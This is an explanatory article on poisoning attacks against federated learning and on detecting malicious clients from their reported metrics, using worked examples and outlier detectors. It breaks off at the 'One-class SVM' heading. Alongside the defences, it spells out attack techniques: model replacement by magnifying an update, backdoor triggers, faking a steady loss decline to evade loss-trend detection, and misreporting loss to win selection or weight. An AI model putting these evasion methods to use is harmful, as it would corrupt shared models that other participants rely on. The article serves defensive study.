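# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning from their training metrics, with supervised and unsupervised outlier detection

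## Federated learning, poisoned clients and the metrics used to find them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Suppose a company wants a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The best training data is what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages. So the company leaves the text on the phones and sends the model to them. Each phone trains the model on its own text and sends back only the changed model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and called the participating devices clients and the coordinating computer the server. Hospitals or banks can also be clients.

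In federated learning, the server never handles the training data, so it cannot check whether a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can return a model that damages the shared one. The server can look for such clients by measuring how well each client's model performs (its loss, and its precision, recall and F1 for every class) and flagging those whose figures stand out from the rest. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) tests this approach on images of handwritten digits.

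### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current model, which for a neural network amounts to a long list of numbers, the weights $w_t$. It picks some of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client splits its own data into small batches, and after each batch $b$ it shifts the weights a little:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

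Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that measures the model's error on the batch. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client steps the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data, client $k$ sends the resulting weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server. (Some systems send the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ instead, which carries the same information. Either one goes by the name of update.) The server then takes a weighted average:

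$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. Three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The new model goes out to the next selection of clients and the cycle repeats. This is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Clients train at some length before each averaging step because computing on a phone costs little and uploading from it costs a lot; with this arrangement McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a single gradient step per round.

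The averaging formula includes no check on where $w_{t+1}^k$ came from. McMahan and colleagues knew that some clients would send corrupted updates, but put the problem outside the scope of their paper. The server may also have to trust the client to report $n_k$ correctly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists clients that train on a small data set and pretend that it is a large one.

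Data are non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") when the clients' data sets differ in distribution, for example in which classes they contain. Researchers often create this condition on purpose in experiments. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common and extreme version in which each client holds only two of the ten digits. Honest clients then return quite different models, so an unusual model is weak evidence that a client is malicious.

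Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. It is used because individual updates can leak private data, but most detectors need to examine those updates. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, B and V P (2026) give this conflict as a reason to look for signals outside the updates. In their system, each client sends its training loss along with its update.

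### How a client poisons the model

Attacks differ in what they aim at and in how the client carries them out, and the literature mixes the two freely.

In an untargeted attack, a malicious client tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, for example by pushing a digit-recognition model towards random guessing. In a targeted attack, the client tries to cause particular mistakes without affecting the model's other predictions, for example by making a road-sign model read only stop signs incorrectly, as speed limit signs.

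As for the means, the simplest is label flipping: the client changes the labels of its training data and then trains exactly as instructed. In the example that *GShield* (2025) gives, a picture of a fish carries the label "dog". Mapakshi and colleagues used a fixed rule for digits,

$$\text{poisoned label} = (\text{original label} + 1) \bmod N$$

with $N$ the number of classes, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The rule touches every class, and they count the attack as untargeted. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) deals with the targeted version, in which the client relabels one source class as one target class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network's design, the loss function or the other clients' data, which makes label flipping about the cheapest attack there is.

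Model poisoning skips the data and alters the update itself before the client sends it. A client might, for instance, train honestly and then reverse the sign of its update, so that the average moves away from the solution. FedAvg also leaves room for something much stronger. Suppose training has nearly settled, so that the honest clients return roughly the weights they received, $w_t$. An attacker, client $m$, wants the next global model to be some model $\tilde{w}$ of its own choosing, and sends

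$$w_{t+1}^m = w_t + \frac{n}{n_m}(\tilde{w} - w_t)$$

When this is substituted into the averaging formula, the factor $n/n_m$ cancels the attacker's small weight, which leaves $w_{t+1} \approx \tilde{w}$. A client with 1% of the examples has to magnify its change a hundredfold, but it can then replace the global model in one round. Raj P V and colleagues call this model replacement. Such a large change is easy to see in the weights, so a careful attacker will use a smaller magnification.

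A backdoor is a targeted attack that changes the model's output only on chosen inputs, usually those containing a mark called a trigger. For example, a backdoored digit classifier may read ordinary images correctly but answer "0" whenever an image has a small white square in the corner. *GShield* expresses this as $F(X + \Delta) = y_t$, where $F$ is the model, $X$ a clean input, $\Delta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, the weights or both. Because the model still does well on clean inputs, defences that rely on performance metrics have difficulty detecting backdoors.

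Researchers disagree about how much harm these attacks do outside the laboratory. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 papers on attacks and found in every one either an assumption that limits the attack's practical use or a fault in the evaluation. Recurring problems included the assumed share of malicious clients and the use of very simple data sets. The review does not deny that the vulnerabilities are real. But a success rate from a small simulation with many attackers is weak evidence of how well an attack would work in a deployment with millions of phones.

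### Removing clients or limiting their influence

If five equally weighted clients send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for a single model weight, the plain average is 10.8, far from the four honest clients' values of 0.9 to 1.1.

The server can deal with this through robust aggregation, which, as Raj P V and colleagues note, does not require it to identify the malicious clients. The median of the five values is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is about 1.03. Applied to each weight separately, such rules limit how far any one client can shift the result, and they treat honest and malicious clients alike. They work only if few clients are malicious, because three colluding clients out of five can set the median.

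The server can instead decide that the fifth client is malicious, leave it out and average the other four, which gives 1.0. This approach is called detection and removal, and it includes searching for outliers among client metrics. Its advantage is that the honest clients keep their full contribution when the detector is right. But if the detector removes an honest client by mistake, the model loses that client's entire contribution and may lose the only examples of some rare class.

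Robust aggregation and client detection overlap. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes Krum, a standard robust rule, as keeping only the update closest to its neighbours, so in effect Krum discards every other client for that round. Bhaskar and colleagues flag clients but only reduce their weight in the average. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) sort clients into trusted, suspicious and untrusted, and exclude only the untrusted ones outright. They argue that robust aggregation, too, can penalise honest clients who hold rare data, because their updates look like statistical anomalies. Non-IID data is therefore a problem for both approaches.

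### Loss, precision, recall and F1

Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* that each client can be evaluated separately because it returns its own model, but that the server does not have the clients' data to evaluate them on. The metrics are the same no matter who does the evaluation.

The loss of a model on a set of $n$ labelled examples is the average error per example:

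$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

For classification, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss on an example is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Loss has no upper limit, whereas precision, recall and F1 all lie between 0 and 1.

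Those three come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each answer for each true class. Here is one for a model that sorts thirty images, ten each of the digits 1, 4 and 9:

| True digit | Model answers 1 | Model answers 4 | Model answers 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

For any one class, the true positives (TP) are the images of that class that the model got right. The false positives (FP) are images of other classes to which the model gave that label, and the false negatives (FN) are images of the class that it labelled as something else. Then

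$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the digit 4, TP is 6, FP is 2 (nines misclassified as fours) and FN is 4. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, because six of the model's eight predictions of "4" are correct. Recall is 6/10 = 0.60, because the model finds six of the ten fours. F1 is 0.67. For the digit 9, precision is 8/12 = 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. For the digit 1, all three metrics are 1.0. Class-wise metrics are useful because the overall accuracy of 24/30 = 0.80 does not show that all the errors are between 4 and 9.

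F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, though Mapakshi and colleagues loosely describe it as the weighted average. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. If a model has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55, but its F1 is only 0.18.

Precision and recall can also be undefined. Recall for the digit 4 is 0/0 if the evaluation data contain no fours, and precision is 0/0 if the model never predicts 4. Software commonly reports both cases as zero. This often happens to honest clients when data are non-IID, and their zero recall for a missing digit looks the same as that of a model that misclassified every image of it.

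A client's metric vector is the list of its figures for one round. With ten classes, three metrics per class and the loss, the vector has 31 numbers.

### The same words one level up

A detector that sorts clients into honest and malicious is itself a classifier, so it also has a confusion matrix, with clients in place of images, and papers report its precision and recall. Raj P V and colleagues list "detection precision/recall" among the usual ways to score a defence. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* uses class recall to measure how much an attack damaged the global model. "Recall fell to 0.6" can therefore mean that a client's model misses fours, that the global model does, or that the detector misses attackers.

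Using separate names for the detector's figures avoids confusion with the models' precision, recall and F1. The detection rate is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, which is its recall for the malicious class. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags.

Suppose 25 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 20 of them, along with 4 honest clients. Its detection rate is 20/25, or 80%, its false-positive rate is 4/75, or about 5%, and five out of six flagged clients are malicious. If only 5 of the 100 clients were malicious and both rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 4 of them and flag about 5 of the 95 honest clients, so more than half of the flagged clients would be honest. Accuracy, the share of all clients classified correctly, is even less informative, because a detector that never flags anyone scores 75% in the first case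 and 95% in the second.

Detectors also differ in the data they learn from. Supervised detection trains a classifier on the metric vectors of clients already labelled honest or malicious. Unsupervised detection takes unlabelled vectors and looks for those far from most of the others. Novelty detection learns only from honest examples and flags whatever differs from them. Calculating the detection rate, even for a fully unsupervised detector, requires knowing which clients were malicious.

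## Who computes a client's metrics, and what poisoning does to them

A client's metric vector depends on who evaluates the model and on whose data, because the same model can score perfectly on one set of labelled examples and fail on another. A client that has flipped its labels can look like the best participant when it evaluates its own model and like the worst when the server evaluates it.

### Self-reported, server-computed and peer-computed metrics

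Self-reported metrics take the least extra computation, because a client computes its loss anyway in order to train. Clients routinely send them in Flower, the open-source framework that Mapakshi and colleagues used for their experiments. In Flower's introductory tutorial, the client sends the server its new weights and a short record of its training loss and number of training examples. Code on the client's machine produces both numbers, and the server has to accept them without checking. FedAvg weights each client's model by its example count, and by default the server also uses the count to average the clients' metrics into one figure. A detector would need each client's record separately, and Flower's *Aggregate evaluation results* explains how to replace the average with a function that receives the separate records.

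Clients can report more than the training loss. In Flower's *Federated evaluation*, the training function can return any results the developer likes, such as loss and accuracy on a tenth of the client's data that is kept out of training. Class-wise precision and recall could be returned the same way. Flower also has a separate evaluation step, in which each client tests the global model on its own test data. A client that has flipped its labels but reports truthfully will report a high loss in this step, because a good global model's predictions don't match the flipped labels, and a low loss after training, because its own model has learned to fit them.

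Mapakshi and colleagues recorded loss and per-class precision, recall and F1 for every client, and ran their detector on the server. They do not say who computed the metrics or on which data.

The server can compute the metrics itself by running each returned model on its own labelled examples, so it doesn't have to trust anything the client reports. To do this, it has to see the individual models, which secure aggregation prevents, and it needs test data that resemble the clients' data. Soltani and colleagues call the assumption that the server has test data strong and, in many scenarios, impracticable. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) makes this assumption and describes a trusted server that scores every update with its own loss function and uses only the best ones. The server can also combine its own tests with the clients' reports.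 In FOCUS, a system that Soltani and colleagues describe, each client reports how well the global model does on the client's data, and the server tests the client's model on benchmark data. The server then compares the two results to judge the quality of the client's labels.

If clients evaluate each other's models, the server needs no central test data. NVFlare's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation* describes the full version, in which every client's model goes to every site, each site runs the models on its local data, and the server collects every model's score on every data set. For 100 clients, that means 10,000 evaluations. The server then relies on scores reported by other clients, and some of those clients may be malicious. Taking the median of each model's scores protects against a few clients that report false scores, but not against a colluding majority.

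In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) leave out this kind of evaluation because it reveals each participant's model to the others. However, they found a problem that affects anyone who combines scores from several data sets. With four participants, they averaged each metric over the participants, weighted by number of examples, and compared the result with the same metric on the pooled data. Accuracy matched exactly, but precision, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, was off by up to 0.39 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) when each participant alone held some class.

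Averaging peers' precision can give a different result from computing precision over all their images. Suppose two peers test a model on 100 images each. At the first, the model predicts "4" ten times and is right every time, so precision is 1.0. At the second, it predicts "4" forty times and is right ten times, so precision is 0.25. The average is about 0.63, but over all 200 images, 20 of the 50 predictions of "4" are right, so precision is 0.40. If the peers send their counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives instead of ratios, the server can add them up and get 0.40.

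### One relabelled class, three evaluations

Suppose a client in a three-class task has 100 examples of each class. It relabels all of class 1 as class 2 and trains a model that fits the new labels perfectly. The model now predicts class 2 for every example of class 1 or class 2, and class 3 for every example of class 3.

The table shows the metrics of that one model on three data sets: the client's relabelled data, a server's test set with 100 correctly labelled examples per class, and the data of an honest peer that has no examples of class 1. Each cell lists precision, recall and F1, and a dash means 0/0.

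| Evaluation data | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's relabelled data | – / – / – | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Server's clean data | – / 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 0.67 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Peer's data without class 1 | – / – / – | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

Measured against the client's own labels, every defined metric is 1.0. On clean data, recall for class 1 is 0 because the model misclassifies all 100 examples. Recall for class 2 stays at 1.0, but only 100 of the model's 200 predictions of class 2 are correct, so precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The metrics for class 3 are unchanged. Relabelling one class as another therefore lowers recall for the source class and precision for the target class. The honest peer detects no errors because it has no examples that the model would misclassify.

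If the software records 0/0 as zero, the malicious client's own report has the same zeros for class 1 as the report of an honest client with no class 1 examples.

The loss behaves similarly. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.001 on examples of class 1 and close to 1 on the rest. The loss is then near 0 on the client's own data. On the server's data, it is 6.9 for the third of the examples in class 1 and near 0 for the others, so the average is about 2.3.

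A label-flipping client can also make honest clients look bad, even if it reports its metrics truthfully. If it acts as a peer evaluator and runs a perfect model on its relabelled data, the model predicts "1" for 100 examples that now carry the label 2. Recall for class 2 is then 0.5, and precision for class 1 is 0.

The rule that Mapakshi and colleagues use, which moves every label up by one, makes the contrast complete if a client applies it to all its data and learns it perfectly. Every class is still present in the client's labels, every metric is 1.0 by those labels, and every metric is 0 on clean data. In their setup, though, malicious clients flip only a specified percentage of their labels, and in that case even a truthful self-report may give the client away. If a client flips a random share $p$ of its labels, similar images carry conflicting labels. Unless the model memorises individual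 images, its average loss on those labels cannot fall below

$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is about 0.33 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.69 for $p = 0.5$, whereas an honest client's loss on easy images can get close to zero.

A malicious client will rarely learn its false labels perfectly. Each round starts from a global model trained mostly by honest clients, and a few passes over the relabelled data may teach the model to classify only some of class 1 as class 2. Recall on clean data then falls less than in the table, and the client is harder to spot.

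### Model poisoning and backdoors

With label flipping, a client's self-reported metrics still describe the model it sends, but with model poisoning they may not. A client can train a model honestly, report that model's true metrics and send different weights. The standard exchange includes no check that the metrics were computed from the weights sent.

Metrics computed by the server or by honest peers describe the weights the client sent, and crude model poisoning makes them much worse. Mapakshi and colleagues used an attack called MPAF (Model Poisoning Attacks via Fake Updates), in which the client takes a poor model, computes the difference between its weights and those of the current global model, and magnifies that difference. Their poor model was randomly initialised, so it guesses labels at random. On ten equally common digits, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%. If a poisoned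 model predicts the same digit for every image, that digit has recall 1.0, precision 0.1 and F1 0.18, and the other nine have recall 0. The loss is 2.3 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, and higher if it is confidently wrong. This should be much easier to detect than the relabelling of one class, because almost every metric in the vector changes.

A backdoor should leave the metrics almost normal, whoever computes them, because clean test data contain no triggers.

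An attacker who replaces the global model with a single magnified update is an exception. Averaging produces a backdoored model that performs well, but the weights the attacker sent lie much further from the previous global model in the same direction, and will probably perform very badly when tested alone. An attacker can avoid this by making smaller changes over many rounds.

### Detecting malicious clients from their loss history

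Bhaskar and colleagues rely on self-reported loss alone. Their method, FL-LTD (Federated Learning with Loss Trend Detection), compares each client with its own past instead of with the other clients. If client $i$ reports an average training loss of $\ell_i^{(t)}$ in round $t$, the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \frac{|\ell_i^{(t)} - \ell_i^{(t-1)}|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)} + \epsilon}$$

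The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula measures only the size of the change, not its direction, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 and a rise from 0.80 to 0.88 both give a relative change of 0.10.

The server flags the client in round $t$ if

$$\left(\Delta_i^{(t)} < \tau_{\text{low}} \ \text{and}\ \ell_i^{(t)} > \ell_{\text{min}}\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta_i^{(t)} > \tau_{\text{high}}$$

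The low threshold detects stagnation, where the loss barely changes although there is still room to improve. Bhaskar and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of free-riding (receiving the shared model without doing the training) or of unreliable training. The condition on $\ell_{\text{min}}$ prevents clients from being flagged when their loss has stopped changing because they have finished learning. The high threshold detects sudden jumps in the loss, which may indicate poisoning.

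An attacker might behave well in every other round to avoid detection, so the server also keeps a counter $m_i$ for each client. A flag sets the counter to a fixed value $M$, and each later round without a flag lowers it by one until it reaches zero. As long as the counter is above zero, the client's update gets a reduced weight $\alpha_{\text{low}}$, a number between 0 and 1. Other clients have weight 1, and the server divides by the sum of the weights. If $M = 3$ and the server flags a client in round 8, the client has reduced weight in rounds 8, 9 and 10 and full weight again in round 11. With five clients and $\alpha_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, its share of the average drops from 20% to 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%. (These values are only illustrations, since Bhaskar and colleagues do not give their settings.)

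FL-LTD was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with non-IID data and five clients, one of them malicious. Each client made one pass through its data per round. After 20 rounds, the global model reached an accuracy of 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with plain FedAvg.

It is hard to say what caused this large difference. In the experiment, the malicious client alters "its reported training loss" and still takes part in aggregation, which Bhaskar and colleagues contrast with attacks that modify gradients directly. But plain FedAvg does not use the reported loss. It averages the clients' weights according to their number of examples, so if a client trains honestly and only reports a false loss, the false report has no effect on the global model. The description therefore does not explain how the attack reduced FedAvg to 0.41. Perhaps the malicious client also sent harmful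 updates. If it did not, reducing its weight would discard honest training, which could well lower accuracy on non-IID data.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy without an attack, a comparison with another defence, a detection rate or a false-positive rate. At most, the result supports the claim that reducing the weight of one client with an erratic reported loss coincided with a better model in one small simulation. Bhaskar and colleagues go further and conclude that monitoring loss "is sufficient for detecting malicious behavior".

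I think a simple attack defeats that conclusion.

A malicious client can make up its losses. For example, it can start at 2.3 and report 10% less each round, reaching about 0.28 after 20 rounds. The relative change is then always 0.10, so if the server's thresholds lie on either side of 0.10, it never flags the client, whatever weights the client sends. The attacker does not need to know the exact thresholds. They have to let honest clients through, so it can train a second model on clean data and report that model's losses.

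### Misreported loss in selection and weighting

In some systems, a false loss changes the global model by itself, because the server uses the reported losses to decide which clients train or how much weight to give each one.

The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual selection procedure, in which the server asks each client for a value that the client computes from local information, then picks clients by those values. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020) introduced a method called Power-of-Choice, in which the value is the current global model's loss on the client's data. The server draws a group of candidates and lets those with the highest losses train, because the model should have most to learn from them. Németh and colleagues cite a result in which Power-of-Choice reached 60%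 accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in half as many rounds as random selection. They also warn that selection creates a new vulnerability, since malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more appealing.

Oort, another selection method, scores clients by loss and speed. *Lotto* (2024) gives the part of the score that concerns data as

$$|B_i| \sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|} \sum_{k \in B_i} \text{Loss}(k)^2}$$

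where $B_i$ is the client's data set. A client with 100 examples and a loss of 0.5 on each scores 50. If it claims a loss of 5 on each, it scores 500.

High loss thus makes a client more likely to be flagged by an outlier detector and more likely to be chosen by these selection methods. A label-flipping client can be selected by Power-of-Choice while reporting its true loss, because a good global model has a high loss on flipped labels.

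*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has the server select the clients that report the highest losses and average the reported losses to estimate how good the global model is. If the average is more than $\gamma$ times the previous round's, the server discards the model and goes back to the last approved one. Suppose $\gamma = 1.5$, ten clients report, and the last average was 0.5, so the limit is 0.75. If nine clients truthfully report 0.5 and one falsely reports 10, the average is 1.45 and the server discards a good model. Attackers can also hide real damage. If the true loss has doubled to 1.0 but four of the ten clients report 0, the average is 0.6 and the server keeps the damaged model. Using the median would stop the first attack but would not reliably stop larger groups of attackers.

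Loss can also determine a client's weight in the average. In q-fair federated learning, which aims to help clients that the shared model serves badly, each client multiplies its update $\Delta_i$ by its loss $F_i$ raised to a power $q$. With $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2.0 counts four times as much as one with the same update and a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the version in which the client sends only the product $F_i^q \Delta_i$. The server then cannot separate the two factors, so an honest client with a high loss can look like a malicious client that has magnified its update. With $q = 1$, for example, a loss of 2 and an update of size 1 give a product of the same size as a loss of 0.5 and an update of size 4.

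Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping 20 trusted labelled examples per class on the server. The server uses them to work out the update that each class would produce, then finds the mixture of class updates that best fits what the client sent. It rejects clients whose mixture is implausibly large, and then those whose updates no mixture fits well. The server can also estimate the client's loss from the mixture, so it doesn't need the client to report it. In tests on four data sets with seven attacks, accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points higher than for the best competing method. The method rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from honest high-loss clients. However, the test conditions were favourable, because each attacked round had four malicious clients and the server could reject exactly four. The method's theory also assumes that examples of a given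 class look alike across honest clients.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, allow for malicious clients that send any gradient and any loss they like. Their system, FedLAW, rewards low losses, so an attacker has a reason to under-report. In each round the server adjusts the list $a$ of client weights to

$$h = a + \eta\beta\, G^\top \tilde{G} a - \beta f$$

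and then keeps only the largest entries, with a cap on each and a total of 1. Here $f$ lists the reported losses, $G$ holds the clients' gradients at the current model and $\tilde{G}$ their gradients at a provisional next model, while $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The last term lowers a client's weight if it reports a high loss. The middle term raises it if the client's gradient points the same way as the weighted average of the others.

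A falsely low loss therefore improves only the last term, and the middle term still penalizes a client whose gradient points the other way. FL-LTD has no such check. In an MNIST experiment where 40% of the clients were malicious and sent inverted gradients, Parsa and colleagues found that the honest clients' weights soon settled while the malicious clients' weights stayed low. Because that attack works through the gradients, the result does not measure how much a client would gain by reporting a false loss.

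Verifying every report would not fully protect the server, because a client can train its model to produce the number the server rewards. *Fairis* (2026) tests this on FairFed, a method that gives more weight to clients whose fairness score (a measure of how differently the model treats two groups of people) is close to the overall score. The attacker added a term to its training loss that pulled its score towards the overall one, and reported the result truthfully. Its weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, while each honest client had 0.325. An equal share would have been 0.333.

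## Four outlier detectors applied to client metrics

The server puts the clients' metric vectors in a table, with one row per client and one column per metric, and looks for unusual rows. Mapakshi and colleagues tried four standard outlier detectors on such a table: robust covariance, one-class SVM, isolation forest and local outlier factor. Each detector scores every client and flags those whose scores lie beyond a threshold.

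These are general-purpose methods, older than federated learning. Scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the user guide of the Python library that Mapakshi and colleagues used, explains that outlier detectors like these assume outliers lie in regions with few data points and so cannot form a dense cluster. But malicious clients that all run the same attack may have metrics similar enough to form one.

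### Preparing the metric vector

The detectors use the 31 numbers in each client's metric vector as features. The ten F1 scores are partly redundant because they are calculated from precision and recall. The loss is the only feature without an upper limit, so if one client had a loss of 1000, the loss would have far too much influence on detectors that measure distances between clients.

Two common ways to bring a feature into the range from 0 to 1 are min-max scaling and rank scaling:

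$$x_{\text{min-max}} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min} \qquad x_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\text{rank}(x) - 1}{n - 1}$$

For five clients they give very different results:

| Loss | Min-max scaling | Rank scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |

Min-max scaling squeezes the first four clients into the range from 0 to 0.0005. The client with a loss of 0.9 may be malicious too, but it is now almost indistinguishable from the client with a loss of 0.4. An attacker who controls two clients could exploit this by sacrificing one to hide the other.

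Rank scaling spaces the clients evenly and discards how extreme the highest value is. The step from 0.9 to 1000 counts as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.6. It also magnifies trivial differences, because losses of 0.400, 0.401 and 0.402 would be spaced just as far apart.

Mapakshi and colleagues normalise each metric "to form a uniform distribution in the interval [0, 1]". This sounds like rank scaling, since min-max scaling leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, but they give no formula. Another option is to subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range. The five losses then become −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.75 and 2498.5, so the ordinary clients remain distinguishable from each other and the extreme one stays far from the rest.

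The choice of scaling matters most for one-class SVM and local outlier factor, which use straight-line distances. Min-max scaling does not affect robust covariance, which measures each feature relative to its own spread, or isolation forest, which picks split points relative to each feature's range. Rank scaling changes the results of all four detectors.

### Robust covariance

Suppose eight clients have the losses and average F1 scores in the table below. Clients H1 to H5 are honest and M1 to M3 are malicious. The two metrics cover similar ranges, so they need no scaling.

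| Client | Loss | F1 | $d^2$, ordinary covariance | $d^2$, robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| H2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| H3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0 |
| H4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| H5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| M1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| M2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 62.5 |
| M3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 68.1 |

The last two columns contain squared Mahalanobis distances. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a client lies from the centre $\mu$ of the data, taking into account how much the features vary and how they vary together:

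$$d^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The five honest clients have their centre at a loss of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.8. The variance is 0.008 for loss and 0.004 for F1, and the covariance is −0.004, because clients with a higher loss tend to have a lower F1. If $a$ is a client's loss minus 0.3 and $b$ is its F1 minus 0.8, inverting the matrix gives

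$$d^2 = 250a^2 + 500ab + 500b^2$$

For H5, $a = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$, so $d^2 = 2.5 - 5 + 5 = 2.5$. A client with a loss of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.9 would be at the same straight-line distance from the centre as H5, but its $d^2$ would be $2.5 + 5 + 5 = 12.5$, because a high loss together with a high F1 is unusual among these clients. For M1, $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.4$, so $d^2 = 90 - 120 + 80 = 50$.

This calculation used only the honest clients, which the server cannot pick out in advance. If it computes the centre and covariance from all eight clients, the malicious ones pull the centre towards themselves and inflate the variance. The distances then range only from 0.6 to 3.6, and M1 appears more normal than three honest clients, an effect statisticians call masking.

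Robust covariance avoids masking by fitting the centre and covariance to the most tightly packed part of the data. The usual estimator is the minimum covariance determinant. It considers every possible subset of $h$ clients and keeps the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a single number that grows with the volume the points occupy. A common choice is $h = (n + p + 1)/2$, rounded down, for $n$ clients and $p$ features. For the eight clients this gives $h = 5$. Of the 56 subsets of five, the honest clients have the smallest determinant, $0.008 \times 0.004 - 0.004^2 = 0.000016$, and the detector arrives at the last column of the table without using any labels. (Software usually also multiplies the covariance by a correction factor, which changes all the distances in proportion.)

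With 100 clients and 31 features, $h$ is 66, and there are about $6 \times 10^{26}$ subsets to try. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's 1999 algorithm, which scikit-learn cites, makes the search practical. It starts from a small random subset, computes its centre and covariance, and replaces the subset with the $h$ points that have the smallest Mahalanobis distances. Repeating this step never increases the determinant. The algorithm runs from many random starts and keeps the subset with the smallest determinant.

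The distance does not distinguish good performance from bad. A client with a loss of 0.1 and an F1 of 1.0 would have a $d^2$ of 10, four times that of any honest client in the table, even though its model is the best. If the server is only meant to catch poor models, it has to check which side of the centre a flagged client is on.

A bigger problem is the number of features. A common rule of thumb asks for more samples than the square of the number of features, which would be 961 clients here. With fewer, the covariance matrix fits the chosen subset too closely and honest clients outside it look distant. If the data are Gaussian and the subset is a random one, the average $d^2$ is $p$ inside the subset and

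$$\frac{p(h + 1)}{h - p - 2}$$

for honest clients outside it. With 31 features and $h = 66$, these averages are 31 and about 63. With 50 clients, the number that Mapakshi and colleagues used for some of their models, $h$ falls to 41 and the average outside rises to about 163. The real subset is the tightest one, not a random one, so the difference will be larger still.

Pooling ten rounds of 100 clients would give 1,000 rows, just above the 961. But metrics improve during training, so honest clients from the first rounds might be the clearest outliers in the pooled table. Reducing the vector to loss and average F1 solves the sample-size problem but hides which class an attack affected.

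Non-IID data can break the method. Suppose each client holds only two of the ten digits and evaluates its own model. For any given digit, about 80 of 100 clients have no examples, and their software may record its recall as 0. Any 66 of those 80 clients then have no variance in that column, so their determinant is 0, the lowest possible value. The 20 or so honest clients that have the digit then lie infinitely far from the centre.

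### One-class SVM

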